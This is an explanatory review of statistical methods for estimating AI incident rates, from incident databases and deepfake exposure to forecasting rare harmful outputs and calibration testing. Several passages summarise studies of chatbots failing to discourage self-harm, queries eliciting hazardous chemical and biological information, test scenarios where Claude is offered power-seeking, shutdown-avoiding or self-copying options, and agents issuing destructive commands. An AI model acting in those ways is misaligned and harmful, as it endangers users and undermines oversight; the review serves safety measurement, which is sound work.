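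The suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in October 2023 shows how far mandatory reports and media-based records can diverge. Cruise's mandatory reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, because its cars had stopped driving. In the AI Incident Database, the monthly average for vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference could easily be chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to news coverage. Exposure had fallen, but incidents had probably become more likely to be reported, so a model fitted only to media reports would not have detected the fall in exposure.

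Adding mileage data is of limited help. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 vehicle incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. This rate appeared to fall over time, which Abraham and colleagues interpret as evidence that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But if the rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would have appeared by chance about a quarter of the time. The incidents also came from several places, while the mileage covers only California, so growth elsewhere could distort the trend.

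### Can GitHub stars measure exposure to deepfakes?

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues had to construct a measure of exposure. They fitted a negative binomial model, which allows for clustering, to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure index) + β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × time² + β₃ × search interest

The researchers built the exposure index from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months because tools become obsolete. They measured search interest by the popularity of the word "deepfake" on Google, to account for changes in media attention.

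Stars are a poor measure of use. Someone who stars a project may never run it, or may use it to make thousands of videos. The index also leaves out commercial services, which need no programming. Using the index as an offset assumes that doubling it doubles the number of incidents, which nobody has shown.

The scale of the index is also a problem. The researchers rescaled it to run from 10 to 100, so it can grow at most tenfold. If the weighted number of stars grew a hundredfold, the model would treat the remaining tenfold growth as an increase in risk per unit of exposure. Multiplying an offset by a constant is harmless because the intercept absorbs the change, but fixing both ends of the scale changes the ratios between months. Recorded incidents rose 66-fold over the period, from about 0.2 a month to 13.2.

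Search interest is also hard to interpret. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the 95% interval implied by the published standard error runs from about 0.85 to 4.2. Even a precise estimate would reflect more than the probability of reporting, because people search for deepfakes when they want to make them as well as after a famous case, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. Adjusting for searches may therefore remove real changes in harm along with changes in attention.

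The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the incidents that the model had not explained. They concluded that deepfake risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. They reached the same conclusion when they changed the rate at which stars lose weight and several other settings. But all of these tests based exposure on stars, so they can't show whether stars are a good measure of it.

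The phase labels were less stable. The main analysis labels the whole period after March 2022 "endemic unmitigated", meaning persistent and not under control. A finer division of the record labels February to September 2025 "rare mitigated", although those months had the most incidents of any period. The exposure index had grown so much that incidents per unit of exposure looked normal again. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect lower risk or only fast growth in the index.

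Small counts also weaken the study's claims about policy. It reports a large fall in risk after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, based on the three months before and after. The database was then recording only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the comparison probably includes only one or two incidents.

### Did chatbots become safer for people at risk of self-harm?

Use can also grow faster than harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often US users sought support about suicide or self-harm from a chatbot, and how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found no direct count of either, so they combined several sources:

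1. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They took 18% as the US share and scaled up for other chatbots using shares of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Added up over each year, this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
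4. They multiplied these by the share of undesired responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's published results as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

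Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while harm per use is falling. But they calculated harm by multiplying use by OpenAI's figures, so the fall comes entirely from those figures, not from the incident databases. An error in the number of users would largely cancel out because it affects both rows, whereas an error in the share of undesired responses would directly change the result.

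The main uncertainty about the trend is whether other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If they handled about a third of the conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all, the overall share of undesired responses would be about 42% instead of 33%. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by 30% instead of 44%.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI measured undesired responses in particularly challenging conversations, so applying the results to every relevant conversation probably overstates the total. The 4 million is also an estimate of undesired responses, and nobody knows how many of them contributed to someone harming themselves.

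Mengesha and colleagues simulated errors in the estimates, allowing the harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the use estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a 58.6% probability that the trend was mitigating, 9.8% that both use and harm per use were growing, and 31.6% that the evidence was inconclusive. These probabilities depend on the error factors, which the researchers estimated roughly. The simulation also treats errors in harm and use as independent, although one estimate was calculated from the other.

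### Forecasting the number of database entries

One small project fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database and forecast about 1,900 incidents for 2030, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. In a test on past years, using earlier data, the model predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024. The actual totals were 98, 149 and 215.

All three totals fell within the 90% intervals, which the project describes as well calibrated. Three years are too few to support this, since intervals that each had only a 50% chance of containing the total would contain all three one time in eight. The developers had also adjusted the width of the intervals using the same three years, and slightly narrower intervals missed the 2023 total.

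Even if perfectly calibrated, the model would predict only how many incidents the database will record. If the database's most active volunteers stopped contributing, the forecast would be too high, even though just as many people had been harmed. The model could not predict such a drop because its forecast totals cannot fall from one year to the next.

### Can experts judge a risk without knowing its rate?

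Pan and colleagues approach AI failures as reliability engineers and work with failures per unit of use. A collection of incident narratives can't yield that rate, no matter how many it contains, because it doesn't measure total use.

Abraham and colleagues agree that their statistical methods could not recover the true pattern of vehicle incidents from the database, but they argue that experts could still judge which phase a harm has reached. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, and they used phases to match their response to what they knew. The same approach might help a regulator judge whether an AI harm is still rare or has become routine.

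They used their own reasoning for the demonstration instead of convening a panel. They excluded Tesla incidents, because a person was supervising the car, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive. They then identified three turning points from the news reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

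That assumption rules out what a regulator would most want to detect. If a software update doubled the crash rate, anyone reasoning this way would attribute the extra crashes to more driving. The researchers acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk, and that determining a phase in principle requires a rate. They also already knew the outcome. A more convincing test would give a panel only the news reports available at the time and compare its judgements with the mandatory record.

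Expert judgement can still help a regulator decide where to ask for better data, but it is not enough to set an insurance premium or to show that a system meets a risk limit, because both need a number. People may also mistake an informal judgement for a measurement. In 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

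Mengesha and colleagues set a stricter rule, that analysts should decline to give an answer if the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100. Three of their five case studies ended without a classification, including one on investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knew how many involved deepfakes or how many people the scammers had approached.

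### What mandatory reporting adds

Mandatory reporting can raise the reporting probability and make it more stable, but most current rules will not produce public incident rates. The EU's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities once its rules for those systems take effect. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish these reports, and its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

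California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers and the most extreme events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a model. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similar, and neither law requires incident reports to be made public. Wei and Heim also list a 2023 Chinese rule that requires companies to report illegal content to the government, but illegal content is a different kind of event from an injury or financial loss.

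These rules could still help the authorities that receive the reports, because a regulator that also obtained usage figures could calculate incident rates that outside researchers cannot. Some incidents would still be missing, since companies can only report those they know about. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and that even a developer may be unable to determine whether its system caused a harm.

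### When the reporting rule changes

A change in what companies must report can look like a change in safety. Using mandatory federal reports on automated vehicles, Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 incidents over an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 1,021 over 187 million in 2025. The rate fell by 42%, from 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles, and they estimated a 91% probability that the trend was downward.

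But the comparison doesn't adjust for the federal rule change on 16 June 2025, which exempted some minor crashes from reporting. Suppose that 60% of the miles in 2025 came after the change, and that the new rule excluded 30% of the crashes companies would previously have reported. The 2025 count would then be 18% lower than under the old rule, and the real fall in the rate would be about 29%. The new rule would have to exclude about 70% of those crashes to explain the whole fall.

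The mileage estimate adds to the uncertainty. The researchers estimated total miles by dividing Waymo's mileage by its share of the industry, which they took as the average of its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles using the first share alone and 7.5 using the second. Adjusting the higher rate for the change in reporting would raise it to about 9.2, almost the same as in 2024. This combination is pessimistic because a share of crash reports is a poor guide to a share of miles, but it shows that 91% confidence is too high.

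An analyst can add a covariate that equals 0 before a rule change and 1 after it. This removes the jump from the trend, but it also removes any real change in safety at the same time, such as one caused by a major software update. If the older reports recorded the cost of damage, applying the narrower rule to both periods would be better. Otherwise, companies could report under both rules for a few months so analysts could estimate how many crashes the new rule leaves out.

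News-based databases have the same problem when their methods change. In November 2024, the OECD monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models, and its staff began reclassifying earlier entries with the new method. Until they finish, increases between 2024 and 2025, such as the rise from 8 to 77 chatbot entries, may partly reflect the switch.

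## How far do these methods reach for language models and agents?

Regression can show how a language model's behaviour in tests varies with recorded conditions, but researchers have mostly applied it to wrong answers rather than incidents. For failures too rare to appear in a test, the main alternative is to measure how close each test query comes to causing one and extrapolate. Estimating an incident rate from either kind of result requires records of real use, which are mostly missing for agents.

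### Which conditions to record

For each task, a company could record conditions such as the model version, the tools available, the agent's permissions, the length of the task, the kind of user and the safeguards in force. Three studies varied some of these conditions in tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of accessing ChatGPT, with and without web search. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied when models give up a correct answer under pressure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from small sets of queries to large ones.

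| Condition | What the three studies varied |
|---|---|
| Model version | Nine models in the study of pressure, four in the main forecasts |
| Tools | Web search on or off |
| Permissions | Nothing |
| Task length | Conversations of up to eight follow-up questions |
| Kind of user | Nothing, because all the queries came from benchmarks or from a model |
| Safeguards | Only indirectly, because ChatGPT's website and its programming interface differ in moderation and hidden instructions |

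Even with a good log, confounding would make the effects of safeguards hard to estimate, because a company may apply its strictest safeguards to its riskiest requests. A test can avoid this by sending the same requests with and without each safeguard.

### Why repeated runs are not independent cases

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so testers often run each prompt several times. Those runs show how the model responds to that prompt, but reveal little about other prompts.

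Suppose the company from the earlier examples tests its agent on ten prompts, 1,000 times each. One prompt always leads to a destructive command and the other nine never do. Because the company has tried only ten prompts, the exact 95% interval for the share of dangerous prompts is 0.3% to 45%, and more runs of the same ten would not narrow it. If the company wrongly treated the 10,000 runs as independent, it would get a failure rate of 10% with a 95% interval of 9.4% to 10.6%.

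*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by giving each prompt its own probability and prior, so the runs of one prompt don't affect the estimate for another. This works less well when failures are rare. With a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely, no failures in 20 runs gives an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5%. If 100 prompts all had that record, their average estimated failure rate would also be 4.5%, even though none of the 2,000 runs had failed. By the rule of three, the upper limit for the average would be 0.15%.

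Mixed-effects logistic regression lies between these two approaches. It adds one term to the usual model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + uᵢ

The new term, uᵢ, is the random effect of prompt *i*. All runs of that prompt share it, so the model accounts for their similarity. The model assumes that the random effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation, σ, estimated from the data. This is partial pooling applied to prompts instead of cities.

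Predicting a total with such a model requires averaging over the random effects. Setting uᵢ to zero gives the risk for a typical prompt, which is lower than the average risk because a few prompts are far more dangerous than the rest. When risks are small, the average is about exp(σ²/2) times the typical risk. With σ = 2, a typical risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to an average of about 7 in 100,000.

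### A safety test with 401 prompts

Encarnación and colleagues used this model to test whether safety results obtained through OpenAI's programming interface (API) also hold for the ChatGPT website. They drew 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant each question three times with web search and three times without, both through the API and on the website. They collected all 4,812 responses within a week.

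The outcome was whether the response matched the benchmark's answer. The covariates were access method, web search and their interaction, with a random effect for each prompt. The table compares the website with the API. The fourth column is calculated from the two accuracies, without accounting for which prompt each response belongs to.

| Benchmark | API accuracy | Website accuracy | Simple odds ratio | Mixed-effects odds ratio |
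|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.66 (0.43 to 1.02) |
| BBQ, search | 77.8% | 75.9% | 0.90 | 0.79 (p = 0.25) |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% | 0.79 | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.92) |
| SafetyBench, search | 80.6% | 84.4% | 1.30 | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) |

The odds ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of a correct response to the same prompt were roughly half as high on the website. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but the paper misinterprets the ratio to mean that website responses were roughly half as likely to be correct.

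The mixed-effects ratios are further from 1 than the simple ones because they compare responses to the same prompt. For example, a model might always answer 80 out of 100 prompts correctly and always answer 10 incorrectly. It might answer the other 10 correctly 70% of the time through the API and 50% of the time on the website. Overall accuracy would then be 87% through the API and 85% on the website, an odds ratio of 0.85, but the odds ratio for the 10 borderline prompts would be 0.43. Only those prompts provide information about the difference. The mixed-effects ratio is better for predicting what happens with a given borderline prompt, and the simple accuracies are better for predicting the total number of errors.

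The results also show why interactions matter. On SafetyBench, the website was less accurate than the API when search was off and more accurate when it was on. A regression without an interaction term would have averaged the two effects to an odds ratio near 1, making the website and the API look equally accurate.

Refusals were much rarer than wrong answers. The model declined to answer six times, on four BBQ prompts, and three of those prompts produced a refusal in only one of three runs. A single run per prompt could easily have missed those refusals. There were too few refusals to estimate how their rate depends on the access method or on search.

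### From test scores to rates in use

The audit took equal numbers of questions from each category within a benchmark, but users don't do equal numbers of each kind of task. Suppose a model fails on 1% of coding tasks and 0.01% of writing tasks. A test with equal numbers of both would give a failure rate of about 0.5%. If 5% of real tasks are coding and the rest are writing, the failure rate in use would be about 0.06%.

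*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by weighting each type of task by its share of real use. Engineers call this set of shares the operational profile. The model also shares evidence between related types of task, such as coding in two languages, and then estimates the probability that a given number of future tasks will all succeed.

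The method needs an accurate operational profile, and it assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents violate this assumption when memory or tools link one task to the next. An agent that saves a false instruction to its memory could fail on every later task that uses it.

### When in a conversation does a model fail?

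Survival analysis models how long it takes for an event to happen. Its basic quantity is the hazard, h(t), the probability of failing at turn *t* of a conversation that has gone well until then. The probability of getting through *t* turns without a failure is:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 10% per turn, for example, 43% of conversations would last eight turns without a failure. The complementary log-log model described earlier becomes a survival model if it is fitted to data with one row per turn and has a separate intercept for each turn.

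Li and colleagues applied survival analysis to nine language models. They began with 700 questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and in each sent up to eight messages pressing the model to change its answer, for example by claiming expertise or appealing to emotion. The event they modeled was the first wrong answer. It was common, occurring in 88 of the 140 conversations used to test the resulting monitor.

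They compared two main kinds of regression. A Cox model multiplies the hazard by exp(βx), much as Poisson regression multiplies a rate. An accelerated failure time model instead stretches or shrinks the time until failure. The covariates were subject, difficulty, model, message length and three measures of how far the messages drifted from earlier text.

Abrupt drift from one message to the next was associated with faster failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But the covariates did not include the type of pressure. If the most persuasive messages also differed most in wording from those before them, the estimated effect of drift would include the effect of their persuasiveness.

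The finding on total drift is even less certain. Li and colleagues conclude that drift accumulated over a conversation protects against failure. But total drift can only grow as a conversation continues, so high total drift may be a result of lasting longer rather than a cause. They also report the opposite of a protective effect. The quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift, which they call high-risk, had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

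The accelerated failure time models appeared to be much better calibrated than the Cox models, but the difference may come from a scoring error. Calibration was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. At the eighth turn, one accelerated model scored 0.000 and the Cox models about 0.45, while giving every conversation the same 63% chance of failing would score about 0.23. The perfect score is hard to believe. The scoring may have treated every conversation as having failed by the eighth turn, including those that ended without an error, which would reward a model for predicting that none would survive.

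Li and colleagues also turned a survival model into a monitor. At each turn it calculates the probability of a failure within the next two turns:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

The monitor raised an alert before the error in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alert in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. This is useful when most conversations fail. If only 1 in 10,000 failed, the monitor would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every failure it caught.

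### Measuring risk before anything has gone wrong

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, start from the case where a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries, sees no harmful output, and then releases it to handle billions. Regression on incidents cannot solve this problem because there are no incidents to fit, and the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs.

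The paper replaces each yes-or-no result with an elicitation probability, the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. Two queries may both have produced a safe response when tested, yet one might produce a harmful response once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

Testers can estimate this probability by running a query many times, but the smaller the probability, the more runs they need. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated its probability directly, without sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence.

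They then forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk**, the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment.
- **Behaviour frequency**, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk**, the probability of at least one harmful output if each query runs once. For elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

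### The extrapolation step by step

The method uses the riskiest test queries to predict how much riskier the worst query would be in a larger deployment:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, *p*, of each test query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate *S*, the share of test queries with a score at least that high.
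4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment of *n* queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b) / a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding ψ is:

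S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

Here μ and β set the Gumbel distribution's location and spread. When ψ is large, the inner exponential, exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), is tiny. Because 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε for tiny ε, S(ψ) is close to that exponential, and log S(ψ) is close to (μ − ψ)/β, a straight line in ψ. The choice of the Gumbel type rests on an analogy with how language models improve during training, so experiments are needed to check whether the line fits.

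Suppose the company measures 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
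| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A million queries, each run once, would produce about 1.3 harmful outputs on average, with about a 74% chance of at least one. Roughly 90% of the expected total would come from the 1,000 riskiest of those queries. Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no harmful outputs.

The forecast depends heavily on the slope of a line fitted to ten points. If the line started from the riskiest test query and its slope, the change in score against log *n*, were a third lower or higher, the last figure in the table would be 1.7% or 16% instead of 6.5%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

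### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving out information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological hazards. For each of the 19, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out this information, and the researchers measured the responses of two Claude models and their base versions.

The second was choosing a misaligned action. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and used them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when asking it multiple-choice questions. In each question, one option had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

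They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. They also tried a simpler baseline, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. They published their average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
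|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, specific harmful sentence | 50 | 240 |
| Aggregate risk, specific harmful sentence | 20 | 330 |
| Frequency of queries that make a harmful keyword likely | 6 | 4,500 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Frequency of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The very small errors for the misaligned choice are less impressive than they look, because when the highest probability is already above 50%, any forecast between 50% and 100% is off by at most a factor of two.

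For the specific sentence, 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error implies that the other 28% were off by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts may therefore be good enough to judge whether any single query will reliably break the model. They are a weaker basis for estimating an incident rate, because tiny probabilities add up over millions of queries.

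Neither method's errors were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. The line through the top ten underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, so it usually overestimated it, which is the safer mistake before a release. The normal distribution underestimated it in 72% of cases.

The normal distribution's failure also matters for mixed-effects models, which make a similar assumption about prompts. A normal distribution can fit most prompts well and still be wrong by a factor of thousands about the rare ones that cause most of the risk. An analyst can use a mixed-effects model to estimate the effects of covariates, but its random effects are unreliable for predicting the most dangerous prompts.

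A smaller experiment ran queries repeatedly and checked the responses for useful instructions instead of one exact sentence. This outcome is closer to what a developer cares about, although software judged usefulness by looking for a keyword. Estimates of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

### Do test queries resemble real ones?

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers divided one pool of queries into a test set and a simulated deployment. Their results therefore show how well the extrapolation works when the test queries are representative, but not whether a developer can collect such queries.

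A mismatch between test queries and real ones has the same effect as a larger deployment. If dangerous queries are ten times as common in use as in testing, then 100,000 real queries carry the risk that was forecast for a million. In the example above, the worst-query risk would be 6.5% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it.

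Scale is a separate problem because the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. A billion real queries would be a million times larger than a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues argue that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but they did not test it because it would have cost too much.

Later work has looked for ways to measure rare outputs with less computation. One is importance sampling, which samples responses from a model altered to produce the harmful behaviour often. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting safe responses as zero, estimates how often the original model would produce the behaviour. If the altered model rarely produces some forms of the behaviour, the estimate will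 usually be too low.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such altered models reproduce the full range of a rare behaviour. The researchers collected 50 million responses from a small model to each of 20 prompts, and studied behaviours with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. No method they tried was faithful to the original model while using little compute. The benchmark keeps the prompt fixed, so it doesn't test extrapolation from one set of queries to a larger one.

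A stronger test of any forecast would compare a rate predicted before release with the rate in real use. Jones and colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did Encarnación and colleagues or Li and colleagues. If the true rate in real use were 1.3 harmful outputs per million queries, a developer would need about 70 million queries to measure it to within 20%. Software would have to screen them, which would create the problem of false alarms described earlier.

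Relating harm to covariates in real conversations is harder still, because it also requires finding out what happened to the user. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, made their self-harm estimates without a direct count of harmful responses or of people harmed. Turning a forecast of outputs into a forecast of incidents requires multiplying it by the chance that an output leads to harm, which may vary with the user.

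### The records that agents lack

For agents, Pan and colleagues argue that the statistical methods already exist and the field records do not. They call for logs that link each failure to the amount of use and to the conditions at the time. Several of these conditions have no close equivalent in a car's crash record:

| Missing record | Why a model needs it |
|---|---|
| Task-hours or tool calls | To calculate a rate instead of a count |
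| Contents and history of the agent's memory | One bad entry can cause failures in many later tasks |
| Actions that safeguards checked, allowed or blocked | Fewer incidents could mean fewer dangerous attempts or better blocking |
| Connections and handovers between agents | An error by one agent can spread to others |
| Versions of the model, tools and policies | To compare rates before and after a repair |

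The record of blocked actions is especially useful. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 destructive commands a month and a safeguard blocks 99% of them, so ten get through. If an update doubled the attempts while the safeguard improved to 99.5%, ten would still get through. A log of completed actions would show no change, even though the agent would now be twice as dangerous without the safeguard.

Laboratory tests can supply some of this detail, including which agent made the first error. But Pan and colleagues point out that most such studies use simulated tasks or deliberately introduced faults. They want field observations to confirm these results before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates.

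A collection of incidents does not fill the gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, a generative system acted as an agent, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends on which events people disclose. If they had disclosed half as many of the harmless events, it would have been 39% with the same amount of harm. Like the databases described earlier, the registry also lacks a measure of total use, and Pan and colleagues consider the registry useful for finding cases but not for estimating rates.

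Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agent security. All of those cases involve an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's twelve categories of where failures arise. The registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker. A forecast based only on InjecAgent would omit such failures, however well it extrapolated.

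## How is calibration tested, do existing models pass, and does it last?

To test calibration, an analyst records a model's predictions before collecting new incidents, then compares the two. Few forecasts of AI risk have been tested this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested their forecasts for ChatGPT. Most were within a factor of two of the observed rate, but one was about 21 times too low. A model that passes can lose its calibration later, because the software, its users and its attackers change.

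### Comparing expected and observed incidents

The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected incidents, or O/E. The expected number is the sum of the predicted risks of all the tasks in the test. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimated the risk.

The company's model predicts 2 incidents per 100,000 tasks without write access and 12 with it. Suppose the company tests it on 2.5 million new tasks:

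| Invented test | Tasks | Expected | Observed | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without write access | 2,000,000 | 40 | 70 | 1.75 |
| With write access | 500,000 | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| All tasks | 2,500,000 | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |

The total is off by only 20%, partly because an underestimate in one group offsets an overestimate in the other.

The calibration intercept, described earlier as the amount to add to every predicted log-odds, comes from fitting a new logistic model to the test data:

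log-odds of an incident = a + predicted log-odds

When incidents are rare, *a* is almost exactly log(O/E), which here is log 1.2, or 0.18.

The calibration slope is the coefficient *b* in a second model:

log-odds of an incident = a + b × predicted log-odds

The model predicted a sixfold difference between the two groups, but the observed rates were 10 and 3.5 per 100,000, a ratio of 2.9. The slope is therefore log 2.9 / log 6, or 0.59, well below the ideal of 1. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain that overfitted models typically have slopes below 1 because their predictions are too extreme.

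There is no agreed cut-off for an acceptable slope. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* counts any slope of at least 0.7 as good. With a slope of 0.7, a predicted sixfold difference would actually be about 3.5-fold.

The intercept should come from the first equation. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* takes both the intercept and the slope from the second and treats a negative intercept as a sign of overestimated risk. In the company's test, the second equation gives an intercept of −3.9, although the model predicted too few incidents. The predicted log-odds are around −10, so a modest change in the slope changes the intercept a lot.

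A calibration curve gives more detail by plotting the observed frequency of incidents against the predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, the curve lies close to the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 while its curve still strays from the diagonal, for instance if medium risks are wrong. They advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts cases into risk groups and produces a p-value. The groups are artificial, the test often misses real errors, and the p-value does not show the size or direction of an error.

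### Why familiar scores mislead

Accuracy is useless here because, as described earlier, a model can score almost 100% by ignoring incidents.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen task with an incident had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen task without one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks tasks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The company's model has an AUC of 0.70 on its original record. Like any measure of discrimination, the AUC can't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall.

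Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that compared two models of cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated the risk. If treatment were recommended above a 20% risk, that model would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

A warning system with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. One that flagged 2,500 of the company's tasks to catch nine of the ten incidents would have an AUC of about 0.95.

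The Brier score and the log score do depend on calibration. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. The log score is the log-likelihood of the test outcomes under the model's predictions, so higher is better. The table shows both scores for forecasts that give every task the same risk, using the company's 250,000 tasks and ten incidents.

| Forecast per 100,000 tasks | Expected incidents | Total squared error | Log score |
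|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0000 | minus infinity |
| 0.4 | 1 | 9.9999 | −125.3 |
| 4 (correct) | 10 | 9.9996 | −111.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 10.0005 | −117.1 |
| 40 | 100 | 10.0320 | −178.2 |

Dividing the squared errors by 250,000 gives a Brier score of about 0.00004 in every row. That looks excellent, but it is almost useless for judging the forecasts. A forecast of zero also gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 10 per 100,000, even though the company had ten incidents.

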